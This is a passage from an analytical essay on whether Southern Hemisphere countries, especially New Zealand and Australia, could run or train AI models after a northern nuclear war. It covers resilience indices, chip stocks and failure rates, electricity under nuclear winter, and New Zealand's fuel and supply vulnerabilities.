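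This seems right, and it applies even more to AI, because one score could not describe both a country's chances of running existing models in the first year and its chances of training new ones a decade later.

### What a count of mentions measures

A country can appear often in the literature because it is resilient or because researchers chose to study it. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand come from a small group of researchers who focus on those two countries. Boyd, a member of that group, is also a co-author of the review and one of the three people who selected and read the documents from the database search. About half the documents came from the specialists, who had no common search method. The search covered only work in English, which probably makes South America appear less often.

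The attention also makes New Zealand look weaker, because the review lists many weaknesses that nobody has documented in the many other countries that share them. Uruguay, by contrast, has many of the right characteristics, but there is very little research on it.

The wording of the review *No Place to Hide?* became more cautious before publication. The preprint's abstract called it the first "systematic" study of the subject and put Australia and New Zealand together at the top. The published abstract drops "systematic" and names only Australia.

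Comparisons that start from general measures of development give somewhat different results. The Global Governance Forum publishes a Global Catastrophic Risk Index, and the 2025/2026 edition, *Putting Risk on the Agenda*, stresses a strong link between poverty and vulnerability. An index that relies on wealth will tend to favour rich countries even where they are likely targets, although wealth does buy food, equipment and competent administration. The 2024 World Risk Poll rates Australia and New Zealand as very resilient but gives Argentina and Uruguay low scores, even though both do well on many of the factors in the review.

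### Nodes of persisting complexity

King and Jones (2021) make the comparison closest to the question of AI in *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of 'Nodes of Persisting Complexity'*. They imagine a worldwide "de-complexification", in which trade, specialised work and advanced technology shrink, and ask which countries might keep an appreciable part of what they had. They call such a country a node of persisting complexity. A country that could still run large computers would certainly be one.

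King and Jones began with the 20 highest-ranked countries in ND-GAIN, an index of how vulnerable countries are to climate change and how ready they are to adapt. They scored each country from one to five on farmland per person, on isolation from large populations, and on self-sufficiency in energy and manufacturing. Five countries scored more than ten points in total. They then divided each country's total by its ND-GAIN rank.

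| Country | Farmland | Isolation | Self-sufficiency | Total | ND-GAIN position | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Iceland | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 1.0 |
| Australia | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 13 | 1.0 |
| Ireland | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 0.6 |

New Zealand's large lead comes entirely from dividing each country's points by its ND-GAIN rank. New Zealand and Australia both have 13 points, but King and Jones divide New Zealand's by two and Australia's by 13. Dividing by a rank makes little sense, because moving from second place to first would double a country's rating, while moving from 13th to 12th would barely change it. The method would also give Norway, which is first in ND-GAIN but has only nine points, a rating of 9.0, compared with New Zealand's 6.5. Norway is missing from the final list only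 because it fell short of the cut-off. Finland, Denmark and Sweden would also rate above Iceland.

The starting list is also poorly suited to nuclear winter, because ND-GAIN concerns a warming climate. Its top 20 includes no South American or African country, so Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay were excluded from the start. King and Jones describe their analysis as simple and low-resolution, and acknowledge that their five-point scores are subjective. For instance, Ireland gets five points for farmland and Canada gets four, although Canada has nearly twice as much per person.

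The self-sufficiency score is the most useful part for AI. Germany and the United States get the full five points, Australia four, New Zealand three and Iceland two. But the United States is a nuclear power and Germany is a NATO member. Among the southern candidates, Australia has an advantage over New Zealand that the final rating does not show.

King and Jones also assume that domestic manufacturing could keep electricity grids working at some level. They recognise that this is a large assumption, calling the grid's dependence on specialised parts from global supply chains a key vulnerability. The assumption is especially generous to New Zealand, whose manufacturing they describe as limited. One of the main things anyone planning for AI would need to find out is whether a small country could keep its grid running without imports, and their method assumes that it could.

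### Industry helps and also makes a country fragile

For AI, the most important conflict in these studies is over industry and digital technology. A large industrial base helps after a loss of sunlight, because factories can switch to making spare parts, and breweries and paper mills to making food. Jehn and colleagues find that after a loss of infrastructure, the societies that cope best rely little on digital technology and complex supply chains. Smallholders who use no fertiliser would keep harvesting roughly what they harvest now. Even an old electricity grid can help. When Russian cyberattacks disrupted the digital controls of Ukraine's grid, its operators went back to running it by hand.

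Damage to industry can also reduce production at factories that were not hit. Jehn and colleagues cite Japan in the Second World War, where the destruction of about 30% of industrial capacity cut production by about 80%. An undamaged factory may produce nothing if it loses one essential supplier. Ending trade would have a similar effect on an undamaged country, because it would remove thousands of suppliers at once.

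King and Jones argue more generally that societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as new technologies and specialised jobs, and come to depend on all of it working. They also report the opposing view that complex societies have many ways to correct themselves and usually recover from shocks, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis. Both views can be true if societies can recover only from shocks below some threshold. A nuclear war that ended most trade would be a far larger shock than any from which a modern economy has recovered, so the financial crisis is weak evidence about what would follow one.

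A region of smallholders might come through a war with its farming almost unchanged, but it would have nothing to run an AI model on. All the serious candidates for AI development are therefore relatively fragile, and they differ in how much they could repair. This favours Australia, which has more industry than New Zealand and far more than Iceland. It also helps Brazil and Argentina, which Jehn and colleagues rate above New Zealand on industry but mark down for high inequality and past political instability.

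The kind of industry a country has matters as well as the amount. Jehn and colleagues point out that a semiconductor fab cannot make vaccines. They class the size of the industrial base as something a government can change only slowly. Stockpiles can be built up faster, and the review recommends holding critical industrial goods to use until a country finds local substitutes. That could work for pump parts or lubricants, but no southern state has a fab that could make a substitute for AI chips.

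## What AI development needs when no new chips arrive

If a war ended the trade in AI chips, a southern state would have to rely on the chips already in the country. Some would fail every year, and nobody could replace them. Even a small stock would be enough to run an existing model, which takes a single server, but not to keep up with the 2026 frontier. Between those extremes, a state's options would depend on how many chips it has, how quickly they wear out, and whether it has the model weights, engineers and electricity to use them.

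### The southern share of AI computing

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100 equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2022. The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The table uses TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which adds up Epoch AI's records of AI clusters by country. The totals appear to include sites that developers have announced but not built.

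| Country | AI computing, built and planned (H100 equivalents) | Share of the top ten's total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 50% |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 29% |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 9% |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 6% |
| France | 2.4 million | 3% |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.5% |
| China | 400,000 | 0.5% |
| United Kingdom | 120,000 | 0.15% |
| Finland | 72,000 | 0.09% |
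| Germany | 51,000 | 0.06% |
| Any one southern country | under 51,000 | under 0.07% |

No southern country was in the top ten, so each had less than Germany. If five southern countries each had almost as much as Germany, together they would have about 0.3% of the total.

The ranking is a poor guide to who leads today. In Epoch AI's list of clusters, one planned campus in Abu Dhabi accounts for 20 million of the Emirates' 23.1 million H100 equivalents, and the American total seems to include a rumoured Meta campus of the same size that Epoch AI marks as unlikely. China's figure is much too low. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that China had smuggled in about 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total, which implies about 2 million overall. The ranking is still useful for the south, because no southern country reached 51,000 even with announced projects included.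 That would have been about a quarter of one percent of the world's stock in May 2026. The records leave out many private and smaller installations, so the true southern figures could be higher.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in Australia, although developers there plan a gigawatt-scale site. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the Oxford researchers who mapped the world's cloud regions in 2024 have since found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, spread over 33 countries. Brazil was the only one of these countries in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The OECD, which publishes similar data, warns that cloud companies disclose which chips they offer in a location but not how many.

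Cheap electricity has done little to change this. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled the trade in AI computing for 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because chips make up most of the cost and sell for about the same price everywhere. Small problems with finance, regulation or trust can cancel out the benefit of cheap hydropower. A southern state with plenty of electricity therefore can't count on having the chips to use it when a war starts.

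The chips would at least be fairly new when deliveries stopped. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide roughly 70% of it. A country that buys more slowly than the rest of the world would have older chips.

### Running and adapting a model

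To run a model, a server has to hold all its weights in fast memory. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, lists one recent type of chip with 141 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of 700 watts. Eight of these chips have 1,128 gigabytes, just enough to hold the model. They draw 5.6 kilowatts, and the whole server draws perhaps 10, about as much as eight households.

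One such server could answer dozens of people at a time, and 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies of the model. Older hardware is useful too. The OECD sorts chips into those that can train models, those that can only adapt and run them, and those that can only run them. The middle group includes the RTX 3080 Ti, a gaming card that people have at home, although the card's small memory limits it to much smaller models.

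Better software would also get more out of the same chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Part of that difference probably comes from newer chip designs, which a country without imports would not get. It could still use any improvements made only in software.

Adapting a model takes more memory but little calculation. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter in use for each token (a piece of a word). Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its parameters at a time, so training it further on a billion tokens of text, such as farming records, would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Changing all the weights needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or at least 114 chips with 141 gigabytes each. With 128 chips, the calculation would take about an hour in theory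 and perhaps a day in practice. Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition, which needs far fewer chips.

So computing would not be the main obstacle at these two levels. A government that wanted a model to advise farmers in a colder climate would have more trouble getting the data, because nobody has grown their crops in those conditions.

Most of the spare parts would be ordinary, such as fans, power supplies, disks, liquid-cooling pumps and optical network parts. Technicians could take many of them from failed servers. A few dozen people could probably run a modest site, if they included electricians and network engineers as well as programmers.

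### Training on a stock that wears out

Between June and August 2026, Oracle delivered at least 131,000 AI chips to Stargate Abilene, a Texas site it leases to OpenAI, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. The target is 450,000. Epoch AI counts each chip of the generation planned there as about 2.5 H100 equivalents. If the delivered chips are of that generation, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in about three months, so 10²⁷ is a reasonable figure for a large training run in 2026.

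The time a run takes is simple to work out:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Suppose a southern state trains a model on 10,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second (about that of an H100). At 40% utilisation, meaning that the run achieves 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 289 days, and one of 10²⁷ would take almost eight years.

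Over eight years, many of the chips would fail. If the same fraction of the remaining chips fails each year, annual output shrinks with the stock, and the stock's lifetime output is limited to its first year's output divided by that fraction. In the first year, 10,000 chips could do about 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations. With 10% failing each year, they could never do more than about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in total.

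*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) contains some of the best published measurements of failures. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times and faults in their memory another 72 times. At that rate, 100 chips would have about 9 faults a year.

| Chips failing each year | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations | Most the stock could ever do |
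|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 7.9 years | no limit |
| 3% | 293 days | 9.0 years | 4.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 9% (from Meta's figures) | 300 days | 13.9 years | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 10% | 301 days | 15.7 years | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 20% | 315 days | never | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |

The 9% is probably too high an estimate of permanent failures, because technicians can often fix the fault that interrupted a run, and one bad chip can cause several interruptions. But Meta's chips were new and ran in a purpose-built data centre with replacements available. Chips in their eighth year, cooled by improvised pumps, might fail much faster. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI chips fail under similar conditions, so the bottom row can't be ruled out.

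Chip failures hardly affect a run of less than a year but would ruin a ten-year run, which wouldn't be sensible to start anyway. A larger stock of chips helps much more than better maintenance. With 50,000 chips, roughly the most any southern country could have had according to the 2025 records, the run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 1.7 years at the 9% failure rate.

The chips would also need fast links to one another, so 50,000 chips spread across 30 buildings around a country would be much less useful than 50,000 in one building. Engineers could truck the servers to a single site, but they would need enough switches and cable to connect them, and many of the newest racks need liquid cooling built into the data hall.

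A state could still train a good model with far fewer than 10²⁷ operations. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which by the same rule of thumb comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The illustrative 10,000 chips could do that in nine days. This estimate excludes the experiments before the main run and the further training after it, which can be a large part of the total computation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore covers research as well as training. Even if this extra work multiplied the total by ten, the job would take about three months.

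A model like Kimi K2 would be far behind the 2026 frontier, and a state that already had a copy would gain little by training another. But the calculation suggests that a chip shortage alone would not stop a southern state from training useful models. The state would also need training text and people who know how to prepare it. Meta's report on Llama 3 has more than 500 authors. A smaller team could manage by following published methods, but it would need at least some people who had trained a large model before, most of whom live in the United States and China.

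### Making the chips

A modern AI chip combines three parts that very few companies can make. Epoch AI tracks them as logic wafers from TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre processes, advanced packaging that joins several pieces of silicon into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all of the packaging takes place in Taiwan. A country that learned to make the logic wafers would still lack the packaging and the memory.

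The Southern Hemisphere has very little chip-making. Its best-known fab belongs to Ceitec, a state-owned company in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and uses a 600-nanometre process. Intel made Pentium processors at that scale in 1994 with about 3 million transistors each, while an H100 AI chip has 80 billion. Australia has research laboratories that can make experimental devices but no factory that could produce modern processors in quantity. Singapore, just north of the equator, has much better fabs, but its most advanced logic lines are still several generations behind those used for AI chips.

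Even in peacetime, companies that already know how to make chips and can buy any machine they need take years to build new manufacturing capacity. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on AI in 2026 for this reason. The United States also depends on China, its main rival, for chipmaking supplies. China supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use and has about 90% of the rare earths they need, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

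Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements in 14 layers. Brookings (2026) concludes that almost no country could own all of it. A southern state that had lost its trading partners would be in a much worse position than the countries Brookings considered, and seems unlikely to make AI chips within 20 years of a war. An old fab might be more useful making simple controllers for pumps and substations, if it could get the chemicals and silicon.

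### Getting hold of the weights

Open-weight models would be the easiest requirement to meet. A trillion-parameter model fits on one large disk and takes a few hours to download over a fast connection. Universities and companies in many countries already have copies. But a state would have only the models that people there had saved before the cables failed, and those models would need the right software and drivers. A government could put the leading open models and everything needed to run them on a few dozen disks at almost no cost, which is probably the best value of all the preparations for AI after a nuclear war.

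The weights of closed models might also be in the country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing from cloud companies: OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. If one of these companies runs a closed model in a southern data centre, that data centre must hold a copy of the weights. There is no local copy to recover if the company only forwards customers' requests to a data centre abroad.

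Local people might be unable to use a copy stored in a local data centre. Cloud companies operate their data centres through a control plane, the software that starts and stops machines and checks who may use them. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* describes how foreign companies run most of the computing on British soil this way. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* finds that American companies operate 48% of data-centre projects outside the United States, measured by investment. If the control plane depended on systems in a destroyed city, servers might continue their current tasks, but nobody could restart them or give them new ones.

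Encryption would make closed models harder to recover. Cloud companies usually encrypt stored files and keep the keys in separate hardware. To answer a question, a server normally has to decrypt the model's weights into its chips' memory, so a running server has a usable copy, although some recent chips can protect that memory too. If the power fails, that copy disappears, and the encrypted file may be useless without the key. Engineers who hoped to recover a closed model would therefore have to keep the servers running from the first hour, when the government would need its diesel for many more urgent uses.

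This would be simpler if the owners cooperated. Before any war, a developer could agree to let its staff in Sydney or São Paulo release a key if headquarters stops responding. Few developers are likely to offer this, because they guard their weights closely and the arrangement would give thieves another target.

### Whether AI could replace missing experts

A small country would be short of people who know how to train models, repair networks or keep a power station running without the manufacturer's help. AI could do some of that work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the best model in early 2025 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about 50 minutes. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would reach about seven hours by the end of 2026, or more if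 progress sped up.

Most of METR's tasks were in software, and a computer could score the answers. The AI agents did worse on messier tasks. That is a problem for a state that needs help with messy work, such as keeping a training run going for months on failing hardware or getting models to run on whatever mix of chips it can find.

A long job also requires an agent to complete many tasks in a row. If the agent had a 50% chance of completing each of five tasks, with nobody to correct it, it would finish the whole job about 3% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the chances would not really be independent. The agent would do far better if an expert checked each step, so AI would be most useful to a country that already had some experts.

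The AI agents that help engineers also need chips. If each engineer's agents used 40 chips around the clock, for example, a team of 100 engineers would need 4,000 chips, or 40% of the illustrative stock of 10,000. A state would have to choose between using its chips to run these agents and using them to train a model.

AI may help most by explaining to electricians how to do repairs that an agent cannot do itself, such as replacing a bearing or rewinding a transformer, if the instructions were in its training data. A country with several thousand electricians and programmers could use a model to retrain some of them for jobs that imports and foreign contractors used to cover. The model would sometimes be wrong, and a wrong answer could ruin equipment that cannot be replaced.

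### Electricity in a nuclear winter

AI would not need much of a country's electricity. Colossus uses 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would draw 15 megawatts, about as much as 12,500 households. Most national grids could spare that even after losing half their output. Training software regularly saves its progress, so operators could run the chips when reservoirs were full and pause them on winter evenings. Servers that people rely on all day, such as those in hospitals, would need a steadier supply.

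Soot would weaken all the main sources of power that depend on the weather. Solar panel output falls roughly in proportion to sunlight, and a 10% drop in wind speed cuts the energy a turbine gets by about 27%. Some places might become windier, so a world average would be little use for planning one country's grid.

Hydropower matters more to several of the southern candidates. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) estimated that 150 Tg of soot would cut the world's rain and snow by about 45%. The effect on a particular river is harder to judge. Less water would evaporate in the cold, and large reservoirs could cover a dry season, but more water would stay in the mountains as snow. The losses would be smaller in a milder nuclear winter.

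Coal, gas, nuclear and geothermal power stations do not depend on sunlight or rain, but the first three need fuel, and all need parts. Families would use more electricity for heating, while closed factories would use less. Data centres would need less cooling, which is a small benefit.

The darkness would be worst in the first few years, when the chips were newest. A government short of power could switch most of them off and store them somewhere dry. Heat and electrical current cause much of the wear in a chip, so storage should slow its ageing, though batteries, seals and some other parts decay even when unused. A state might reasonably run a tenth of its chips through the cold years and save the rest.

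### Electromagnetic pulses, cut cables and attacks

The first part of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) lasts less than a millionth of a second and can destroy small electronics, including the digital controls of power stations. A later, slower part drives currents through long power lines and can overheat large transformers. The fast part reaches only places with a line of sight to the explosion. A burst 400 kilometres up would affect places within about 2,200 kilometres this way, so the fast part of a pulse from that height over the American bases on Guam would not reach the Australian mainland.

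Southern states would probably escape the direct effects of high-altitude nuclear explosions unless they were targeted, but they could still lose satellites. Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, put out some streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away. The radiation it left in orbit disabled several satellites over the following months. A war with a few such explosions could cut off satellite internet in the south as well as the north.

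Experts disagree about how badly a HEMP would damage a grid within its reach. A commission set up by the US Congress warned of blackouts lasting a year or more. The Electric Power Research Institute (2019), which American utilities fund, concluded in *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse and the Bulk Power System* that one burst could black out a region but would be unlikely to destroy large numbers of big transformers. Most southern states could not make large transformers, and buyers often wait two years or more for one even now. Without imports, a country that lost its transformers might never fully recover from a blackout that could otherwise end within days.

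Losing submarine cables would not by itself stop AI development, because neither training nor running a model needs the internet once the weights and software are on site. The loss would mainly affect users of closed models hosted abroad, cloud regions with foreign control planes, and engineers who rely on online help. Fishing boats, anchors and earthquakes cause some 150 to 200 cable faults a year worldwide, which a small fleet of specialised ships repairs. If those ships stopped sailing, countries with only a few cables could lose their connections one at a time, even if nobody attacked the cables.

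Data centres have already become targets in a conventional war. Amazon reported that in March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks knocked out power, and water used on the fires did further damage. An enemy who wanted to stop a southern state from taking the lead in AI would not need a nuclear weapon. If the state kept most of its chips in one building, which is best for training, a few drones or a saboteur could destroy them, and nobody could replace them.

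## New Zealand

Researchers have probably studied New Zealand's prospects after a nuclear war more closely than those of any other country not expected to be a target. Toby Ord thought it would keep most of its technology and institutions through a nuclear winter. Boyd and Wilson quote this claim and reject it. They agree that the country would have plenty of food. But its farms, trucks and power stations all depend on imports, and Boyd and Wilson think the end of trade could cause industry to collapse anyway. That matters for AI because the country could not run servers without a working power grid.

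### Two studies from the 1980s

The worry about trade is slightly older than the theory of nuclear winter. In March 1982, Preddey, Kjellström and colleagues advised the Commission for the Future, a government body, in *Future Contingencies 4. Nuclear Disaster* that New Zealand could escape the worst of a northern war. They thought the loss of trading partners would do the most serious harm, and that fallout and other weapon effects were unlikely to be the main source of damage. N.A. Wilson, one of the group's five members and then a hospital intern in Auckland, is apparently the Wilson of Boyd and Wilson. A companion report on world economic disaster was still unfinished when the government moved to abolish the Commission.

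A larger study followed in 1986 and 1987 under the New Zealand Planning Council, another publicly funded body. Wren Green, an ecologist, led it with Tony Cairns and Judith Wright. The NZ$125,000 budget came from the compensation France paid for bombing the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland. Prime Minister David Lange promised another $500,000 if the team found a feasible way to survive, according to the 1986 newspaper report *Compensation linked to ‘nuclear winter’ study*.

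The team wrote a scenario in which New Zealand is not a target, has little time to prepare and loses all trade with the north. It then asked more than 300 people and organisations what would go wrong in their own fields, both immediately and six months later. The team did no research of its own, as Green explains in *Nuclear War* (2022), his update of the study. The respondents included people who ran the ports, hospitals and power stations, but the figures they gave were still expert guesses about something nobody had experienced.

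Fallout would be a minor problem. Experts estimated that a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere would expose each New Zealander to about 2 rem of radiation over 50 years, compared with 10 rem from natural and other everyday sources. Yet in a survey for the study, 46% of people named fallout as the most serious consequence of a nuclear war, and only 4% named the loss of trade.

More than 80% of New Zealand's trade in 1987 was with the Northern Hemisphere and another 17% with Australia, and the pattern has changed little since, according to Green's *Nuclear War Impacts on Distant, Non-Combatant Countries* (2024). The team roughly estimated that losing the northern markets could immediately cut employment by 40–50%. Without imported insulin, more than 6,000 people with severe diabetes would die within a year unless somebody learned to make it locally. Most medicines would run out in three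 to six months at normal rates of use, or within two years under strict rationing.

Contributors disagreed about what the government would or should do. Some doubted that officials with frightened families would make good decisions. Others expected the government to take draconian powers, while optimists hoped it would share power with communities. A working party described three possible outcomes: panic and breakdown, repression by the central government, and a flexible arrangement in which regions largely ran themselves. Fuel shortages would make regional autonomy more likely, since officials and goods could not travel far. Autonomy might be the most humane outcome, but it would hinder AI development, because regions short of supplies would have little reason to send their servers and engineers to a national site.

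All political parties warmly welcomed the study, but it had almost no effect. Officials began preparing a second, deeper study inside the Ministry for the Environment, but it was soon abandoned without explanation. Green later told the NZ Herald, in stronger language, that nothing had happened.

### How an unbombed country could lose its industry

Boyd and Wilson describe how New Zealand could collapse, starting with the disruption of shipping. New Zealand is the most isolated temperate land mass in the world and depends on foreign shipping lines. After a war, many of the factories that make the goods those ships carry would be gone. Imports of lubricating oil, ball bearings, tyres, valves, fertiliser ingredients and all advanced electronics would stop at about the same time.

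Diesel would run short next. New Zealand's only oil refinery, at Marsden Point in Northland, stopped refining in April 2022 and became an import terminal. The country still produces high-quality crude oil in Taranaki but exports it. Green estimates that this oil could meet about 10% of current fuel needs if an Australian refinery had the capacity to process it and a tanker were available.

New Zealand had enough diesel onshore on 8 November 2026 to last 25.7 days at normal use, according to the weekly *Fuel stock and shipping updates* (2026) from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). A separate government reserve of 87.5 million litres would add about eight days. The fuel would last longer if the government cut consumption quickly.

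| Diesel use after the last delivery | How long the onshore stock would last |
|---|---|
| Normal | 34 days |
| Half of normal | 68 days |
| A quarter of normal | 4.5 months |
| A tenth of normal | 11 months |

A government that acted on the first day could make New Zealand's diesel last most of a year, but it would have to stop nine-tenths of the activity that uses it. Road freight uses about 80% of the diesel and carries nearly all the food. The main cities hold only two or three days' supply of fresh vegetables. Some regions, including the West Coast of the South Island, get even their fuel by truck.

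Boyd, Wilson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that growing enough wheat to feed the whole population could take as little as 5.4 million litres of diesel a year in a normal climate, about what the country now uses in half a day. New Zealand would have to grow far more wheat than it does now, and colder weather would raise the fuel needed per tonne. Still, the estimate suggests that a government could prevent a fuel shortage from causing a famine by reserving a small part of its diesel stock for farming at the start.

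Breakdowns would do slower damage. New Zealand has little advanced manufacturing and could not make many of the replacement parts its machines need. It also lacks people who can repair some of those machines, so companies often fly in foreign specialists to fix essential equipment. A dairy factory or water plant might run normally for a year and then stop for good because one component failed.

Each failure would also make others harder to repair. A technician needs a vehicle to reach a broken substation, the vehicle needs tyres and fuel, and the pump at the fuel depot needs electricity. Boyd and Wilson borrow the idea from ecology that slow changes, such as a shrinking stock of fuel or parts, can push a system past a threshold, and it then settles into a different state. They think that state could be a farming society at an 18th-century level.

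They give no probability or timetable for this and don't model the decline, so it is better to treat it as a possible outcome than as a forecast. The country would also start with several million undamaged vehicles, most of them idle for lack of fuel, that mechanics could strip for parts. It would still have its workshop tools and library books. The 1987 study's experts assumed that people would recycle and improvise, so the argument is about whether they could do it faster than things broke.

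Communications could fail much earlier than machinery. Five fibre-optic cables carry nearly all of New Zealand's international traffic, and Boyd and Wilson note that some major banks keep operational data abroad. Shops depend on electronic payments, and when a national payment network failed briefly in December 2022, customers without cash could not buy groceries. A longer failure in the first week of a crisis would make it hard to pay essential workers.

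Microsoft opened a group of data centres around Auckland in December 2024, and Amazon opened another in September 2025, so Green's 2024 statement that effectively all of New Zealand's cloud computing took place in American facilities is out of date. Banks and ministries can now keep their data in the country, although foreign companies still control the machines. In peacetime, the government could ask these companies to disconnect the machines for a day to test whether they would keep working after losing contact with headquarters.

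### Electricity and the aluminium smelter

New Zealand's best asset for AI is its electricity. According to Green's figures, hydropower supplied about 58% of it in 2024, geothermal fields 18% and wind 6%, while coal and gas supplied 16%. Experts consulted for the 1987 study expected the hydro stations to keep running for more than two years without major problems. Two years is much longer than the diesel stock would last, but much shorter than the life of an AI chip. After that, engineers would have to repair, recycle or replace imported components.

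The largest single user of electricity is the aluminium smelter at Tiwai Point, at the southern end of the South Island. It takes up to about 570 megawatts, roughly an eighth of the country's electricity. It runs on imported alumina, so it would have to close soon after the ships stopped. Closing it would free enough power to replace most of what coal and gas now supply. The same power could instead run about 380,000 AI chips, at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus uses. That is many times more chips than any southern country had in the 2025 records.

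Most of New Zealand's people and new cloud data centres are in the North Island, and power from the south reaches them through cables under Cook Strait that the country could not replace by itself. When full, the hydro lakes hold enough water to generate only about a tenth of the electricity the country uses in a year, so a winter of snow instead of rain would soon cause shortages. Geothermal stations would be steadier, though their hot, mineral-laden water damages pipes and turbines.

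A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would be worse. In one version of the 1987 scenario, a bomb explodes 400 kilometres above eastern Australia, and the pulse also reaches New Zealand. Experts thought engineers could restore perhaps a quarter of the electricity supply within ten days and 40–50% after a year. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because New Zealand would be near the limit of the pulse's range (Auckland is about 2,150 kilometres from Sydney) and the American utilities' research found less danger to large transformers than earlier warnings suggested. But power stations now contain far more vulnerable electronics than in 1987.

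### The fuel shock of 2026

The war on Iran partly tested these fears in New Zealand and Australia. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and on 2 March Iran announced the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries 20 million barrels of crude oil and fuel a day. New Zealand buys its fuel from South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia, which all refine crude from the Gulf, according to *Fuel Framework* (2026), a guide by the law firm Buddle Findlay.

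New Zealand's official stock figures overstated how much fuel was in the country. On 1 March it reported 54 days of diesel, but more than half was still at sea. If supplies had stopped completely, the country could have lasted three or four weeks with rationing, RNZ (2026) reported. By law, importers must hold 28 days of petrol but only 21 days of diesel, according to MBIE's *Impact of the Middle East conflict on our fuel security* (2026), although farms and trucks need diesel. Those stocks can include fuel on ships in New Zealand's waters.

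*Fuel Supply Disruption* (Twomey and West, 2026), an analysis for the ministry, reports that New Zealand had lost no cargoes by 14 April, six weeks after the closure. Higher prices were the main limit on demand. The typical diesel price had doubled, which Twomey and West expected to cut demand by 6–7%, although some panic buying in March hid the effect. MBIE's *Fuel supply disruption response* (2026) reports that the government entered phase 1 of its fuel plan on 27 March and that people used less fuel than usual. In November the ministry said the supply chain was still running smoothly.

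Under MBIE's *Updated approach to the Diesel and Petrol Fuel Response Plan 2026* (2026), compulsory fuel allocation would begin only in phase 4, when there would not be enough fuel to meet demand. MBIE considers this unlikely. Even then, users would mostly manage their own cuts. Finance minister Nicola Willis called the arrangement "self-managed but compulsory", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Fuel rationing to be considered only in severe crisis*. This might work for a cut of a fifth, but it seems very unlikely to achieve the nine-tenths cut needed to make the diesel last a year.

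Australia had more trouble. By mid-March rural areas had shortages, and the government let companies run down their compulsory stocks, which freed about five days' worth of national oil consumption, according to Oil & Gas Advancement's *Australia Moves to Boost Fuel Supply Amid Iran War Risk* (2026). The government also allowed dirtier fuel for 60 days. *All Choked Up* (2026), from the AICD, an association of company directors, describes growing concern that a longer interruption would lead to rationing. But stocks recovered quickly, and in April they were higher than before the war, according to SBS's *Australia now has more fuel on hand than before the war*.

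In May, New Zealand was at level 2 of its National Fuel Security Plan. The government had cut fuel tax by 32 cents a litre and secured more than 450 million litres of extra diesel, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *We are currently at Level 2 of the National Fuel Security Plan* (2026). Australia seems to have avoided national rationing. The Australian Government's *Fuel statistics* (2026) show that in mid-October, 86 of Australia's 8,167 service stations had no diesel, and the pump price in the largest cities was still about a dollar a litre higher than before the war. Hannam (2026), in *Tethered to chaos*, put the extra cost of imported fuel at $21 billion.

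| | New Zealand | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fuel refined at home | none | about 20% |
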